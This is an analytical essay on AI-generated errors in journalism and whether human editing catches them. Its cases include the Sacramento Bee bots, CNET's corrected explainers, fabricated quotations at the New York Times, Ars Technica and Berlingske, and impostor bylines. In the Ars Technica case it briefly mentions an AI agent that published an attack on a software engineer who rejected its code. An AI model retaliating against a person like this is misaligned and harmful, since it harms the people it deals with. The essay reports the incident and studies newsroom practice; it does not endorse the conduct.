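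That Wednesday the *Bee*'s wildfire bot reported a fire in Ventura County, California, that did not exist. Cal Fire, the state fire agency, noticed the error and told the paper. By the time SFist wrote about it, the *Bee* had replaced the report with a correction. The paper blamed a system error involving data from the National Interagency Fire Center. SFist suggests that the bot's fire was a 500-acre one in Valencia County, New Mexico. Either the data or the *Bee*'s software could have introduced the wrong county. The bots were publishing dozens of posts a day, and the *Bee* promised in a disclaimer only that journalists had reviewed the templates, which could not show whether a reported fire existed.

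Gannett, the American newspaper chain, had a more obvious failure in August 2023. It had approved a service called LedeAI, which turned high-school sports scores into short match reports. One report in the *Columbus Dispatch* contained template placeholders instead of the two teams' mascot names. Readers mocked it and other stilted reports on social media, and Gannett paused the experiment at the end of the month. The score could have been correct, so vetting the data would not have helped, but anyone who read the first sentence would have seen the problem.

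### A photograph and a phone alert

In 2020 Microsoft ended the contracts of dozens of journalists who had chosen and edited stories for its MSN news pages, and gave more of their work to software. MSN republished articles that established news organisations had already edited. That June the software put a photograph of the singer Leigh-Anne Pinnock on an article about her bandmate Jade Thirlwall's experiences of racism. Thirlwall complained publicly. Microsoft said it replaced the photograph as soon as it learned of the mistake.

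As with the wrong photograph in the invented bridge article, checking the draft would not have helped, and the subject made the consequences worse.

Apple's software introduced errors even later, after publishers had sent out their stories. Its AI condensed alerts from news apps on iPhones into brief summaries. One summary, displayed with the BBC's logo, falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the shooting of a chief executive, had shot himself. Another, The Mill reports, said that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested.

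The BBC complained formally about Apple's AI-generated news summaries, and press groups including Reporters Without Borders joined in, according to DailyAI's *Apple pulls AI-generated news from its devices after backlash* (2025). Apple suspended the summaries in January 2025, about a month after the BBC's complaint. The BBC could edit its own alerts, but it could not review Apple's summaries of them before readers saw them.

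### Politico's archive and its live coverage

Politico's Report Builder was a better test of curating only the inputs, because it drew on articles that Politico's own journalists had reported and edited. Subscribers to Politico's premium service could request a report on a policy subject and receive about 500 words with a headline and citations to those articles. No editor saw the text before subscribers did.

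When Politico staff members tried out the outlet's AI tool, one asked what two nonexistent groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about (Tani, 2025, *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*). The tool replied that the weavers were worried about data privacy and that the plumbers were focused on a bill about taxing tips. Another report generated by the tool referred to the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022.

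Better reporting in the archive would not have prevented either error. The staff member's question introduced the fictional groups, and an article about *Roe* may have been accurate when Politico published it. A curator could remove every outdated article, but subscribers presumably want an archive partly for its history.

Politico's product team fixed some of the errors that staff reported, including the one about *Roe*. Its managers compared the tool to a search engine and pointed out that it was still in testing. At a hearing on the journalists' complaint, the deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, accepted that the faulty output he was shown did not reflect reality. But *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) reports that he argued newsroom standards did not apply, because the product and engineering teams had built the tool and editorial staff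 didn't review what it wrote. Subscribers who see Politico's name on a report may well expect an editor to have reviewed it.

The second tool, Live Summaries, covered the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate as they happened. Politico chose the events, and the software's text went straight to a prominent place on the homepage. The journalists' union says one summary misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars. The union also alleges, according to Talking Biz News, that Politico quietly removed errors, bypassing its normal correction process.

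In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that both tools had broken the union's contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the ruling found that Live Summaries had appeared without human editing. MediaPost's *AI Fail* describes the tool as under editorial control, but so fast that editors could barely keep up. Both descriptions could be accurate if editors could intervene but nobody had to approve a summary before it appeared. In that case, editors were correcting summaries after publication, under severe time pressure, on the site's busiest page.

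*Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that Politico's leaders said they respected the ruling. In 2026 the company agreed to close Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO*, published by CWA, the union's parent organisation. So Report Builder stayed available for months after its errors became public. However, the ruling was about a contract, and most of the published detail comes from the union that won. Nobody has reported what share of the reports contained errors.

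### A test in Belgium

Ventures Media publishes the Belgian editions of *Elle*, *Marie Claire* and *Forbes*. In 2025 its technical team used AI to write whole articles for the magazines' websites and published them under invented names. An executive later told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that the articles were part of a limited test and that no editor had reviewed them.

The Brussels Times' *Flemish broadcaster discovers massive AI use in popular magazines* reports that two fictional authors accounted for more than half of *Elle*'s online articles from March to May. Another fictional author, "Femke", was credited with 44 of the 46 articles that appeared on the *Psychologies* site in June, and the company admitted it had been wrong to present her as a psychologist. One author's photograph came from a website that generates faces of people who don't exist. VRT's fact-checkers discovered this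 after the articles had been appearing for months.

After VRT contacted Ventures Media, the company removed the profiles and labelled the articles as AI-generated. At first the label also falsely said that the editorial team had reviewed and edited the articles, which contradicted what the executive had said. The company later deleted that claim.

The only known falsehoods are the authors and the label, and people at the company were responsible for both. VRT exposed the deception but did not check the articles' facts, so the case shows very little about how accurate unreviewed AI articles are.

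### The summer reading list

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a special section called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer". It recommended 15 books, only five of which existed, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. The other ten were invented titles attributed to real authors, such as *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende.

The newspaper had licensed the section containing the list from King Features, a syndicator owned by the magazine company Hearst. King Features had obtained it from a freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, who used AI for research and, as Fortune (2025) reports, did not double-check the results. King Features said that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI.

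Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, read the section before it went to print. Its spokesman, Victor Lim, told 404 Media that the company had never reviewed the inserts it bought from King Features because it assumed a newspaper publisher's own editors would have checked them. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had already printed the same list the previous Thursday. The wire editors Gieber watched in Wisconsin also trusted their supplier, but they looked at the copy.

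WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* reports that a fifth of the *Sun-Times*'s staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier. If Lim is right that the company had never reviewed these inserts, even a full staff would probably have published this one unchecked. The cuts may still have mattered, for example by leaving fewer people who might have leafed through the section out of curiosity.

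The list became a scandal on Tuesday, May 20, when 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* published Buscaglia's admission and Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) covered the reaction. By then the list had been in readers' hands for two days in Chicago and five in Philadelphia. King Features dropped Buscaglia. The *Sun-Times* removed the section from its electronic edition but could not take back the printed copies. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem* reports that Melissa Bell, chief executive of the newspaper's owner, said subscribers would not have to pay for that edition.

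Buscaglia called the mistake obvious. Someone with a library catalogue could have looked up 15 titles in perhaps a quarter of an hour. The writer, the syndicator or either newspaper could have done it, and a check by the syndicator would have protected every paper that bought the section.

The *Sun-Times* has since required licensed material to meet the paper's own editorial standards and carry a clear label, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). Readers could have learned from such a label that the newsroom hadn't produced the section, but not that *Tidewater* didn't exist.

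### Two newsrooms whose rules required a check

The Danish newspaper *Politiken* had built an AI tool that drafted fact boxes from its own archive, and its rules required a person to check and approve the result. In May 2025 it published a fact box about an author that gave false information about his books and prizes. Its editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, said that someone had used an open AI tool instead of the approved one, and that nobody had verified the text. The paper corrected the box and apologised. Tobitt does not say who found the errors or how long readers could see them.

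Lewin's warning about closed channels applies here. *Politiken* had restricted what its own tool could read, but that did not stop an employee from opening another tool. The published correction differed slightly from Kestler's account, linking the errors to tests of the archive-based tools. On either account, the errors got into the paper because the human check was missing.

McClatchy, which owns the *Sacramento Bee*, uses what it calls a Content Scaling Agent to rewrite its journalists' articles for different audiences. The company told the journalists' union that the tool does not add, change or invent facts. In April 2026 the *Bee* used it for a new version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and that version contained a sentence that mixed up the experiences of different women.

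Journalists did review this article. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) says that the reporters behind the original story read the new version before publication, as company policy required, but missed the mistake. McClatchy's head of local news, Greg Farmer, also said that its journalists had reviewed it. The article was changed shortly after publication because an editor questioned which anonymous witness had made a certain statement. Neither account makes clear whether an editor had also seen the article before publication. The *Bee* removed the sentence without printing a correction.

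Review failed here even though the reporters knew the material better than almost anyone and the software had worked only from their own story. This is a reason not to assume that a reviewer would have caught every error in the unreviewed cases.

### Where the errors arose

This comparison covers ten failures. It excludes McClatchy, where review took place, and Ventures Media, where the reported falsehoods were not errors in the articles' facts. The table treats the Quakebot story as unreviewed because the timing suggests it was.

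| Failure | Where the error arose | What a reviewer would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Los Angeles Times*, 1925 earthquake | Input | The date on the alert |
| *Sacramento Bee*, false earthquakes | Input | Time for the USGS to withdraw its reports |
| *Sacramento Bee*, false wildfire | Unclear | A check with Cal Fire |
| Gannett, missing mascots | Later | Only the article |
| Microsoft, wrong singer | Later | The finished page, and knowledge of the band |
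| Apple, false summaries | Later | The original alert |
| Politico, Live Summaries | Later | The stylebook and a record of events |
| Politico, Report Builder | Later | The cited articles and current knowledge |
| Summer reading list | Input, for the newspapers | A library catalogue |
| *Politiken*, fact box | Later | A reference source on the author |

Three errors were already in the input, and six arose later. This split depends on where the pipeline starts, because one company's hallucination can become another's source material. The reading list counts as an input error here, but it would count as a later error if the pipeline started with Buscaglia, whose AI system invented the books.

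Review before release could have caught nine of the ten failures. The exception is the false earthquakes in Northern California, because a reviewer who checked promptly would have found them listed by the USGS itself. Reviewing every item would have been impractical for Apple and Report Builder, whose software wrote for individual readers on demand. An ordinary editor could plausibly have prevented the remaining seven failures, but in most cases only by looking something up.

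Choosing suppliers more carefully would have helped much less, even against the three input errors. The USGS is about as good a source on earthquakes as a Californian newspaper can get, and King Features was an established syndicator. To catch the errors, someone had to examine the particular alert or list. The reading list arrived as finished pages, so vetting the input properly and reviewing the output would have been the same job.

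### What a list of failures leaves out

Nine out of ten almost certainly overestimates the share of errors that reviewers would catch. A list like this includes only errors that someone noticed, and the errors outsiders notice tend to be ones an attentive editor could have noticed too. A nonexistent book attributed to a famous novelist is easy to expose. If Gannett's software had named the wrong scorer in a school football match, the scorer's family might have noticed, but the mistake would probably never have received national attention.

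The split between input errors and later ones is also unreliable, because incident lists, like the accuracy audits, can miss errors that came from a trusted source. The false earthquake reports were discovered because the USGS corrected its error within hours. Less diligent suppliers may have caused many errors that nobody has traced.

Collections of incidents have these gaps too. Tobitt asks readers to send in cases that Press Gazette has missed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, generally accepts only incidents already reported elsewhere, except for variants of known cases. Errors that a publisher quietly deletes, as Politico allegedly did, may never reach either collection.

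Systematic checks can find far more errors than people happen to notice. CNET corrected 41 of 77 AI-assisted stories, but only after criticism of one of them prompted a full audit. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who used AI summaries to write a blog about journalism, had noticed invented quotations in two of his posts and left them uncorrected. When a reporter from the Dutch paper *NRC* checked all 53 posts, he found that 15 contained quotations he couldn't verify.

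Errors that editors catch before publication are even less visible, since a newsroom has little reason to announce them. *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, is an exception. Its editors delayed an issue in June 2025 after identifying seven commissioned articles that they strongly suspected AI had written. Without records of such catches, incident lists can't show what share of errors editors catch.

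Known failures don't show how much automated text was right. Quakebot had covered hundreds of earthquakes by 2017, and iMediaEthics quotes a report calling the Santa Barbara story Quakebot's first known major failure. That could be a better record than many human reporters have. A newsroom with five public failures in 10,000 unreviewed items has a lower failure rate than one with two in 1,000 reviewed items, even though it adds more cases to the list. Publishers rarely release the totals needed to make this comparison.

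## Failures that passed a human editor

In November 2022 CNET Money, the personal-finance team at the American technology news site CNET, began using an in-house AI tool to draft short explainers on subjects such as savings and loans. According to CNET, editors outlined each story before the tool drafted it, then expanded and edited the draft. The team published 77 of these stories and later corrected 41 of them.

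CNET's corrections began after the news site Futurism reported in January 2023 that CNET was publishing AI-written articles without making this obvious to readers. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, replied that an editor "with topical expertise" had reviewed and fact-checked every story. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) pointed out three mistakes in an explainer on compound interest, one of the articles she had highlighted. Finance professor Michael Dowling confirmed two of them.

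Once alerted to errors, CNET's staff found more, including a passage that confused two ways of quoting an interest rate. The final correction ran to more than 160 words, according to Keys's *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors*. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* lists five errors from that correction.

### The right number in the wrong sentence

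The article said that someone who deposits $10,000 at 3% interest, compounded once a year, will earn $10,300 in the first year. In fact the saver earns $300 and ends the year with $10,300. The usual formula is

A = P(1 + r/n)^(nt)

where P is the deposit, r the annual interest rate, n the number of times a year the bank adds interest, and t the number of years. A is the final balance, in this case 10,000 × 1.03 = 10,300. To get the interest, you have to subtract the deposit. The article gave a version of this formula as the way to calculate compound interest and left out the subtraction. An editor who checked the example with a calculator would have got exactly the number on the page.

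That may be why the error got past the editor. Nobody outside CNET knows what the editor did, but someone who understands savings accounts can easily read "earn" as "have" because the sentence is about a balance. The editors had also planned the story, so they knew what the paragraph was meant to explain. The beginners the article was written for were the most likely to take the sentence literally.

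The other mistakes were harder to catch because neither sentence looks wrong unless the editor knows the subject or looks it up. The article said that a borrower with a $25,000 car loan at 4% pays a flat $1,000 in interest each year. Borrowers normally owe interest only on what they haven't yet repaid. With equal monthly payments over five years, the interest is about $916 in the first year and $118 in the last, or roughly $2,600 in total instead of $5,000. The article also said that a one-year certificate of deposit, a savings product with a fixed term, compounds only once. Futurism found one at Chase that compounds daily and one at Capital One that compounds monthly.

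Gizmodo argued that editing AI text differs from editing a person's writing. An editor can usually assume that a writer tried to get things right, and be most suspicious of passages where the writer seems unsure. AI text gives few signs of uncertainty. A former CNET employee told The Verge that the writing was nearly indistinguishable from that of the human staff. CNET also published up to 12 of these stories in a day, which can't have helped. Futurism suggested that the editors' attention had drifted, as happens to safety drivers in self-driving cars. That is plausible, and experiments on automation bias have tested it more directly than CNET's case can.

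CNET's owner, Red Ventures, had some warning. The Verge's *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers, staffers say* reports that executives presented early results from the AI writing tool at a company meeting in October 2022. The tool produced drafts faster than people did, but editing them took much longer than editing a staff writer's copy. It also wrote plausible sentences that were false and copied phrases from its training material. It is unknown how much time editors had for these drafts, but if they had no more than for ordinary ones, the company could have expected errors to get through.

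### What the 41 corrections measure

Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that CNET corrected 41 articles. That does not mean all 41 were false. CNET said that only a small number needed substantial correction, and that the minor problems included incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language. Some corrections replaced phrases that were too close to someone else's. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* notes that Guglielmo did not say how many stories needed each kind of correction.

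CNET's total is 53% of the stories. In Maier and Meyer's audit of American newspapers, people found factual errors in 48% of stories that humans had written and edited. The rates are similar, but CNET's stories were easier to check. Newspaper stories are full of names, quotations and fresh events, while CNET's explainers covered topics an editor can look up, such as how to close a bank account.

CNET hasn't published how many errors its editors removed from the drafts, so neither percentage is a detection rate. But when the same team rechecked the 77 stories for mistakes, it found something to correct in more than half of them, so it was able to find many of the errors it had missed in the first round of editing. CNET said that in a handful of stories, either the editor hadn't used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copied text.

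### Quotations that nobody said

A false quotation can be even harder to notice than a wrong interest rate, because an editor's general knowledge of the subject may make the quotation more convincing.

On April 14, 2026, the *New York Times* published a false quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. In the quotation, attributed to a speech in March, he called members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" and said they should resign that night and stand for election again. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, had not checked it.

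The quotation began as a summary of Poilievre's position, so anyone who followed Canadian politics would have recognised the general view. But in the April speech that the *Times* later quoted instead, he proposed letting constituents petition to remove a member who switches parties, which is much milder than demanding a resignation the same night. An editor could have discovered the difference only by checking the quotation against the speech.

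A reader named Iris questioned the quotation in a reply to the reporter on social media the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The quotation also appeared in print, on page A7, before the *Times* corrected it on May 1, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The error was public for 17 days, 16 of them after Iris questioned it. In the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the paper said the reporter should have checked what the tool returned, but did not mention the editing.

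At Ars Technica, another technology site, senior AI reporter Benj Edwards started with the right source, a blog post by software engineer Scott Shambaugh about an AI agent that published an attack on him after he rejected its code. Edwards wanted to extract exact quotations from the post for his notes. By his account, which Tobitt reports, the first AI tool he tried refused to process the post, apparently because it described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. Edwards, who was ill at the time, ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he mistook for quotations and never compared with the original.

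Ars Technica published the article on February 13, 2026, without contacting Shambaugh. When he saw it, he wrote that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed", according to Techdirt. The site took the article down two days after publication, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Its *Editor’s Note* (2026) acknowledged that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that the site had dismissed Edwards.

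In May 2026, a journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* was writing about a report by Denmark's independent economic advisers on protecting drinking water. The journalist used an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier *Berlingske* article, but the tool never received that article. It produced experts and quotations anyway, and the newspaper printed them.

B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) names the three professors. A journalist at a rival paper, *Information*, found no trace of two of them. The third name belonged to a real researcher, but he worked at a different university and had never spoken to *Berlingske*. *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations. One was from the advisers' report, which said that purifying water would have to become much cheaper to be preferable to a ban, "despite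 uncertainty" about both estimates. The printed quotation left out the uncertainty. This is the same kind of error as dropping "may" and "up to" from the council report on the Mill Lane bridge.

It is unclear how thoroughly anyone edited these three articles, but even a good edit for style, structure and clarity would have left every false quotation in place. Checking the quotations against their sources would have been quick. Shambaugh's blog post was online, and searching it for each quotation would have taken a minute or two. At *Berlingske*, an editor who asked for the document behind the experts' comments would have learned that the tool had never processed it.

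Reading a sample of the reporters' other work would probably not have alerted editors to the problem. An outside consultant reviewed the *Berlingske* journalist's articles since the start of the year and found no further breaches of the AI rules, only small errors unrelated to AI in four of them. Ars Technica also reviewed Edwards's recent work and found no other problems. One careless use of a tool in months of sound reporting is difficult to catch unless someone routinely checks quotations.

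Both publications already had rules against what happened. Ars Technica has since banned reporters from using AI to extract or summarise anything they then attribute to a named source. The ban would prevent the error earlier if reporters follow it, but someone still has to notice violations.

### Authors who were not who they claimed to be

In some cases the problem was the writer's identity. Tobitt describes how someone impersonated Caroline Williams, a British science journalist, and sold *Science* magazine an article about the heartbeat's effect on the brain. The real Williams later saw the original draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written", but several rounds of editing made it good enough to publish.

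The editors removed faults that might have made someone suspicious. This was normal work on a weak draft, and it didn't require them to find out who had sent it. *Science* learned of the deception three months after publication, from posts in which Williams warned editors about the impostor. It removed the article in September 2026. It had found no specific factual errors, but two quotations came from other writers' published stories. The managing news editor, John Travis, said his team and the people interviewed had communicated with the impostor only by email.

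Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, spent nearly a month editing a piece by "Daniel Robson", who apparently didn't exist. The editor-in-chief, Les Perreaux, had accepted the piece partly because Robson had bylines in several Canadian publications. Perreaux later called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". The editing then increased the magazine's trust in Robson, because he responded helpfully to extensive feedback. Lewin's suggestion that people become reluctant to waste effort they have already put in may apply here too.

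In a trust cascade, several checks look independent but are not. If five publications accept a writer because a sixth already has, the writer has been checked at most once, and not at all if the sixth skipped the check. Relying on a trusted supplier can have the same effect. OpenAI found an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 articles under seven false bylines. The publisher of one Florida newspaper printed a column under one of these bylines without verifying the author, because it came from a think tank that regularly sent him material.

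Asking to speak with Robson cast more doubt on his identity than a month of editing at Policy Options had. When he pitched an investigation to Türkiye Today, its managing editor asked for a video call, and Robson refused. After Türkiye Today raised concerns, the *Ottawa Citizen*, which had published him three times, tried to verify who he was. He said he couldn't speak because of dental surgery and couldn't meet anyone because of a trip to France, then said he was insulted and stopped replying.

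In May 2025 *Wired* published a story by "Margaux Blanchard", then took it down after her unusual request about payment led editors to question her identity. The *Mississippi Free Press* became suspicious of a columnist in 2026 when the name on the invoice did not match the byline. Both newsrooms ended up checking who the writer was by accident, because they had to arrange payment after publication. Checking identity at the start would take little extra work, because a newsroom has to know whom it is paying anyway.

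Wired's case is weaker evidence against editing than the *Science* case. Wired said the story had not gone through a proper fact-check or a final edit by a more senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both. Fact-checkers might well have exposed the story by trying to contact the people in it. Press Gazette could not verify most of the named people in Blanchard's published articles.

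Business Insider removed two essays by Blanchard after Press Gazette started asking about her. It then searched its archive and took down more because of concerns about their authors or their truthfulness, removing 38 in the end. As at CNET, a problem found by outsiders led the publication to find many more in work it had already approved.

The *Ottawa Citizen* now checks identities by requiring new opinion writers to live in Ottawa or spend time there often, and to meet a staff journalist in person. This will keep out impostors, but also many genuine writers who live elsewhere. Travis plans to use phone and video calls, and admits that this is "probably not a perfect system". Knowing who wrote an article also doesn't make it accurate, since Ars Technica and the *Times* knew who their reporters were and still published inaccurate articles.

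### A name added at the end

In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for the *Plain Dealer* in Cleveland, returned from her honeymoon to find her byline on a story on the paper's website, Cleveland.com. She had not written or read any of it. The site removed her name, said it had been added in error, and credited the story to its Express Desk, where staff edit articles produced with AI tools.

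If the byline was added after the edit, an editor could have checked every sentence in that story and still missed the mistake. Cleveland.com has not said whether a person or a program added the byline. Either way, this is a publishing error, like Microsoft's photograph of the wrong singer. A program could prevent most errors of this kind by blocking any byline the reporter has not confirmed.

### Who found the errors

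Readers could see all nine of these errors before anyone at the publication acted on them.

| Publication | Where the error arose | Who first found it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, compound interest | Drafting | A rival outlet | Soon after publication |
| *New York Times* | Research with an AI tool | A reader | One day after publication |
| Ars Technica | Taking notes from the right source | The person quoted | Within two days |
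| *Berlingske* | Research, with the source missing | A journalist at a rival newspaper | The same month |
| *Science* | Choosing the author | The journalist impersonated | Three months after publication |
| Wired | Choosing the author | Its own staff | Soon after publication, over payment |
| Business Insider | Choosing the author | A trade publication, after another editor's tip | After publication |
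| Policy Options | Choosing the author | Another news outlet | The following year |
| Cleveland.com | Publishing | The reporter named | About a week after publication |

Outsiders were the first to discover the failure in seven of the nine cases. Wired's staff noticed something odd about a payment, and Durbin noticed her own name. Most of the people who found the failures had information the editor lacked or hadn't looked for. For example, Shambaugh knew what he had written, and Futurism had asked a finance professor.

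The table lists only failures, so it leaves out the errors that editors caught, but Tobitt mentions some successes. In 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local in Toronto, commissioned an article from a freelancer, Victoria Goldiee, and began to doubt that she was in Toronto. He contacted a doctor she claimed to have interviewed, then people quoted in her earlier articles, and they denied speaking to her. Four publications removed work of hers that their own editors had approved. Unlike those editors, Hune-Brown had checked whether the interviews took place.

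### Weak editing or the wrong kind of check

One explanation for these failures is that human editing is a weak check on AI text. CNET says knowledgeable editors fact-checked every story, yet elementary errors remained. The *Sacramento Bee* case is stronger evidence, because McClatchy's reporters were reading an AI rewrite of their own article and knew the facts better than almost anyone, but still missed a sentence that confused different women's experiences. Giving editors the sources will therefore not always be enough to catch errors.

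The other explanation is that most of these editors checked the prose and not the facts. This fits the quotations and the false authors better, because searching a blog post for a sentence or asking a new contributor for a phone call takes no unusual skill. CNET's audit also supports this explanation, although the team had more reason to be careful the second time, because it already knew of one embarrassing error and journalists elsewhere were watching.

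Red Ventures seems to have accepted at least part of the second explanation. Dupré reports in *CNET’s Owner Preparing to Restart Publishing AI-Generated Content* that executives, in leaked audio, promised an expert board to fact-check every AI-assisted article, links to sources inside the drafts, and a more accurate plagiarism checker. Those changes would give editors some of what they needed. But the company had promised expert review before, and the same executives said that experts had looked at most of the AI articles on CNET’s sister site Bankrate, "but not all of them".

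The second explanation is probably right for most of the nine cases, but it does little to justify an ordinary approval step. An editor who approves AI drafts with no sources attached and little time for each one is mostly checking the prose, and could improve every article while catching almost none of the false quotations.

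## Interviews with editors and software developers who check AI work

Editors can check facts as well as prose only if they have time. Christoph Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations how long their people spend checking AI work: Schibsted Media, which owns the country's largest newspaper, VG; Bergens Tidende, a regional daily that Schibsted also owns; and Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in Røros. None had measured it, so he had to rely on estimates. Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen, declares ties to all three. Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre he directs, and he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom.

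VG publishes about 200 new articles a day, and an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the suggestion, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

If VG's rate was close to the average, the second model saved its journalists from reviewing about 33 suggestions a day. It makes sense to put such a cheap check before human review. But the rejection rate of one in six is not the first model's error rate, because the second model may have rejected some good suggestions and approved some bad ones. Two language models can also miss the same errors. To find out how much the second model contributes, VG would have to count how often journalists reject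 suggestions it has approved.

According to the newsletter News Machines, VG's editor-in-chief, Gard Steiro, showed fellow newsroom leaders mistakes made by another of VG's AI products, VGX. It had named the Swedish king as Norway's head of state, and had included its internal reasoning in a published summary. Any Norwegian journalist would have noticed the error about the king at once, so probably nobody had read that text carefully before it appeared.

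### Checking a summary of your own story

Reporters at Bergens Tidende publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper does not currently let AI write them, but AI writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks the short version, then an editor does. The paper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, estimates that a reporter who knows the story needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check it, and that the editor needs another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.

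On these figures, reporters need at most 40 minutes to check 20 short versions and would need 60 to 100 minutes to write them. The editor's review adds 20 to 40 minutes, although an editor would presumably want to review versions written by reporters too. If editors skipped those, the slowest checks, including the editor's, would take about as long as writing.

Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. He says hallucinations almost never occur. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

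Trattner argues that checking takes little effort for the person who did the original work, because that person already knows what a right answer looks like, while anyone else has to find out first. He contrasts Bergens Tidende with two surveys of office workers. In one, by the software company Workday, employees said they lost nearly 40% of the time AI saved them to rework. In the other, by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. Trattner acknowledges that these workers were handling longer documents, so the surveys are weak support for his argument.

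The kind of mistake Vold describes supports it better. A summary that leaves out the main point may contain no false sentence, so an editor who doesn't know the story has nothing to object to, while the reporter who wrote the story can see the omission immediately. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) similarly notes that journalists who verify what an AI research tool returns are not checking what it left out.

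Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". She was talking about AI-generated content in general, whereas Vold meant one narrow task. Trattner can't tell whether that task produces fewer errors or whether reporters who know the material just spot them more quickly. Short summaries can contain errors too. The Daily Beast, an American political tabloid, tried using AI to write its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error got through despite its guardrails, as Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

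Even the ideal checker will miss some errors. If a reporter got a fact wrong in the story, the summary will probably repeat it, and the reporter will approve it. Reporters can also overlook errors the AI introduces, as reporters at the *Sacramento Bee* did in an AI rewrite of their own article. Knowing the facts makes a check quicker, but it may sometimes make the check less reliable, because the checker can read the right meaning into a wrong sentence.

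### When the checker did less of the work

Cleveland.com's arrangement differs slightly from Bergens Tidende's. Its reporters gather the facts, and an AI rewrite specialist, Joshua Newman, uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into articles. Newman and the reporter both check the result. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that the AI's most common errors are in quotations. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, says reporters produce as many stories as before and have an extra day for reporting in the field.

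Atassi also says no AI error has reached publication. This is weak evidence that there were none, because she said it at most a couple of months after Newman started, and Maier found that people who spot errors rarely report them.

A reporter who interviewed a farmer in person can probably recognise a false quotation from the farmer. But some of the desk's articles start with a press release or meeting transcript that a reporter forwarded. If nobody in the newsroom attended the meeting, a proper check means reading the transcript, which takes up much of the time saved. The site's editor, Chris Quinn, has suggested giving the rewrite job to reporters straight out of college. They would learn what makes a good story but would be less likely to notice when something is wrong.

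Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) give two examples of what happens when the checker knows less in *The GenAI Catch-22*. They interviewed nine managers and journalists at four Norwegian news organisations before and after the 2025 parliamentary election. (Reisjå was on leave from one of them, the public broadcaster NRK.) Each organisation published a quiz that matched voters with parties, and the journalists making the quizzes used AI extensively for the first time.

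The broadcaster TV2 assigned a student intern to make its quiz. She had political experience but had never made one before. She used AI tools to search and summarise the parties' programmes, and asked follow-up questions whenever an answer looked wrong. She didn't always check answers that looked right, and by her count this let four or five errors into the quiz. An economics journalist caught another problem, a phrase about "working capital" that opponents of the wealth tax use as an argument. The intern said she would have preferred to do the work by hand if she'd had time.

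NRK's quiz maker was the most experienced of those interviewed and used AI the least. He had planned to use it a lot, but it made errors, some serious, and correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. NRK had already added more parties and questions to the quiz because it expected AI to help, which left him with what he called "an insane amount of work".

This complicates Trattner's argument. The NRK journalist knew the subject well, but even an expert has to open a party's programme to find out whether the AI has described its policy correctly. Checking is quick for someone who has already done the same work, and general expertise only partly substitutes for that. The intern's checks were also quick, but because she skipped some of them, so a short checking time doesn't show that the checker knew the answer.

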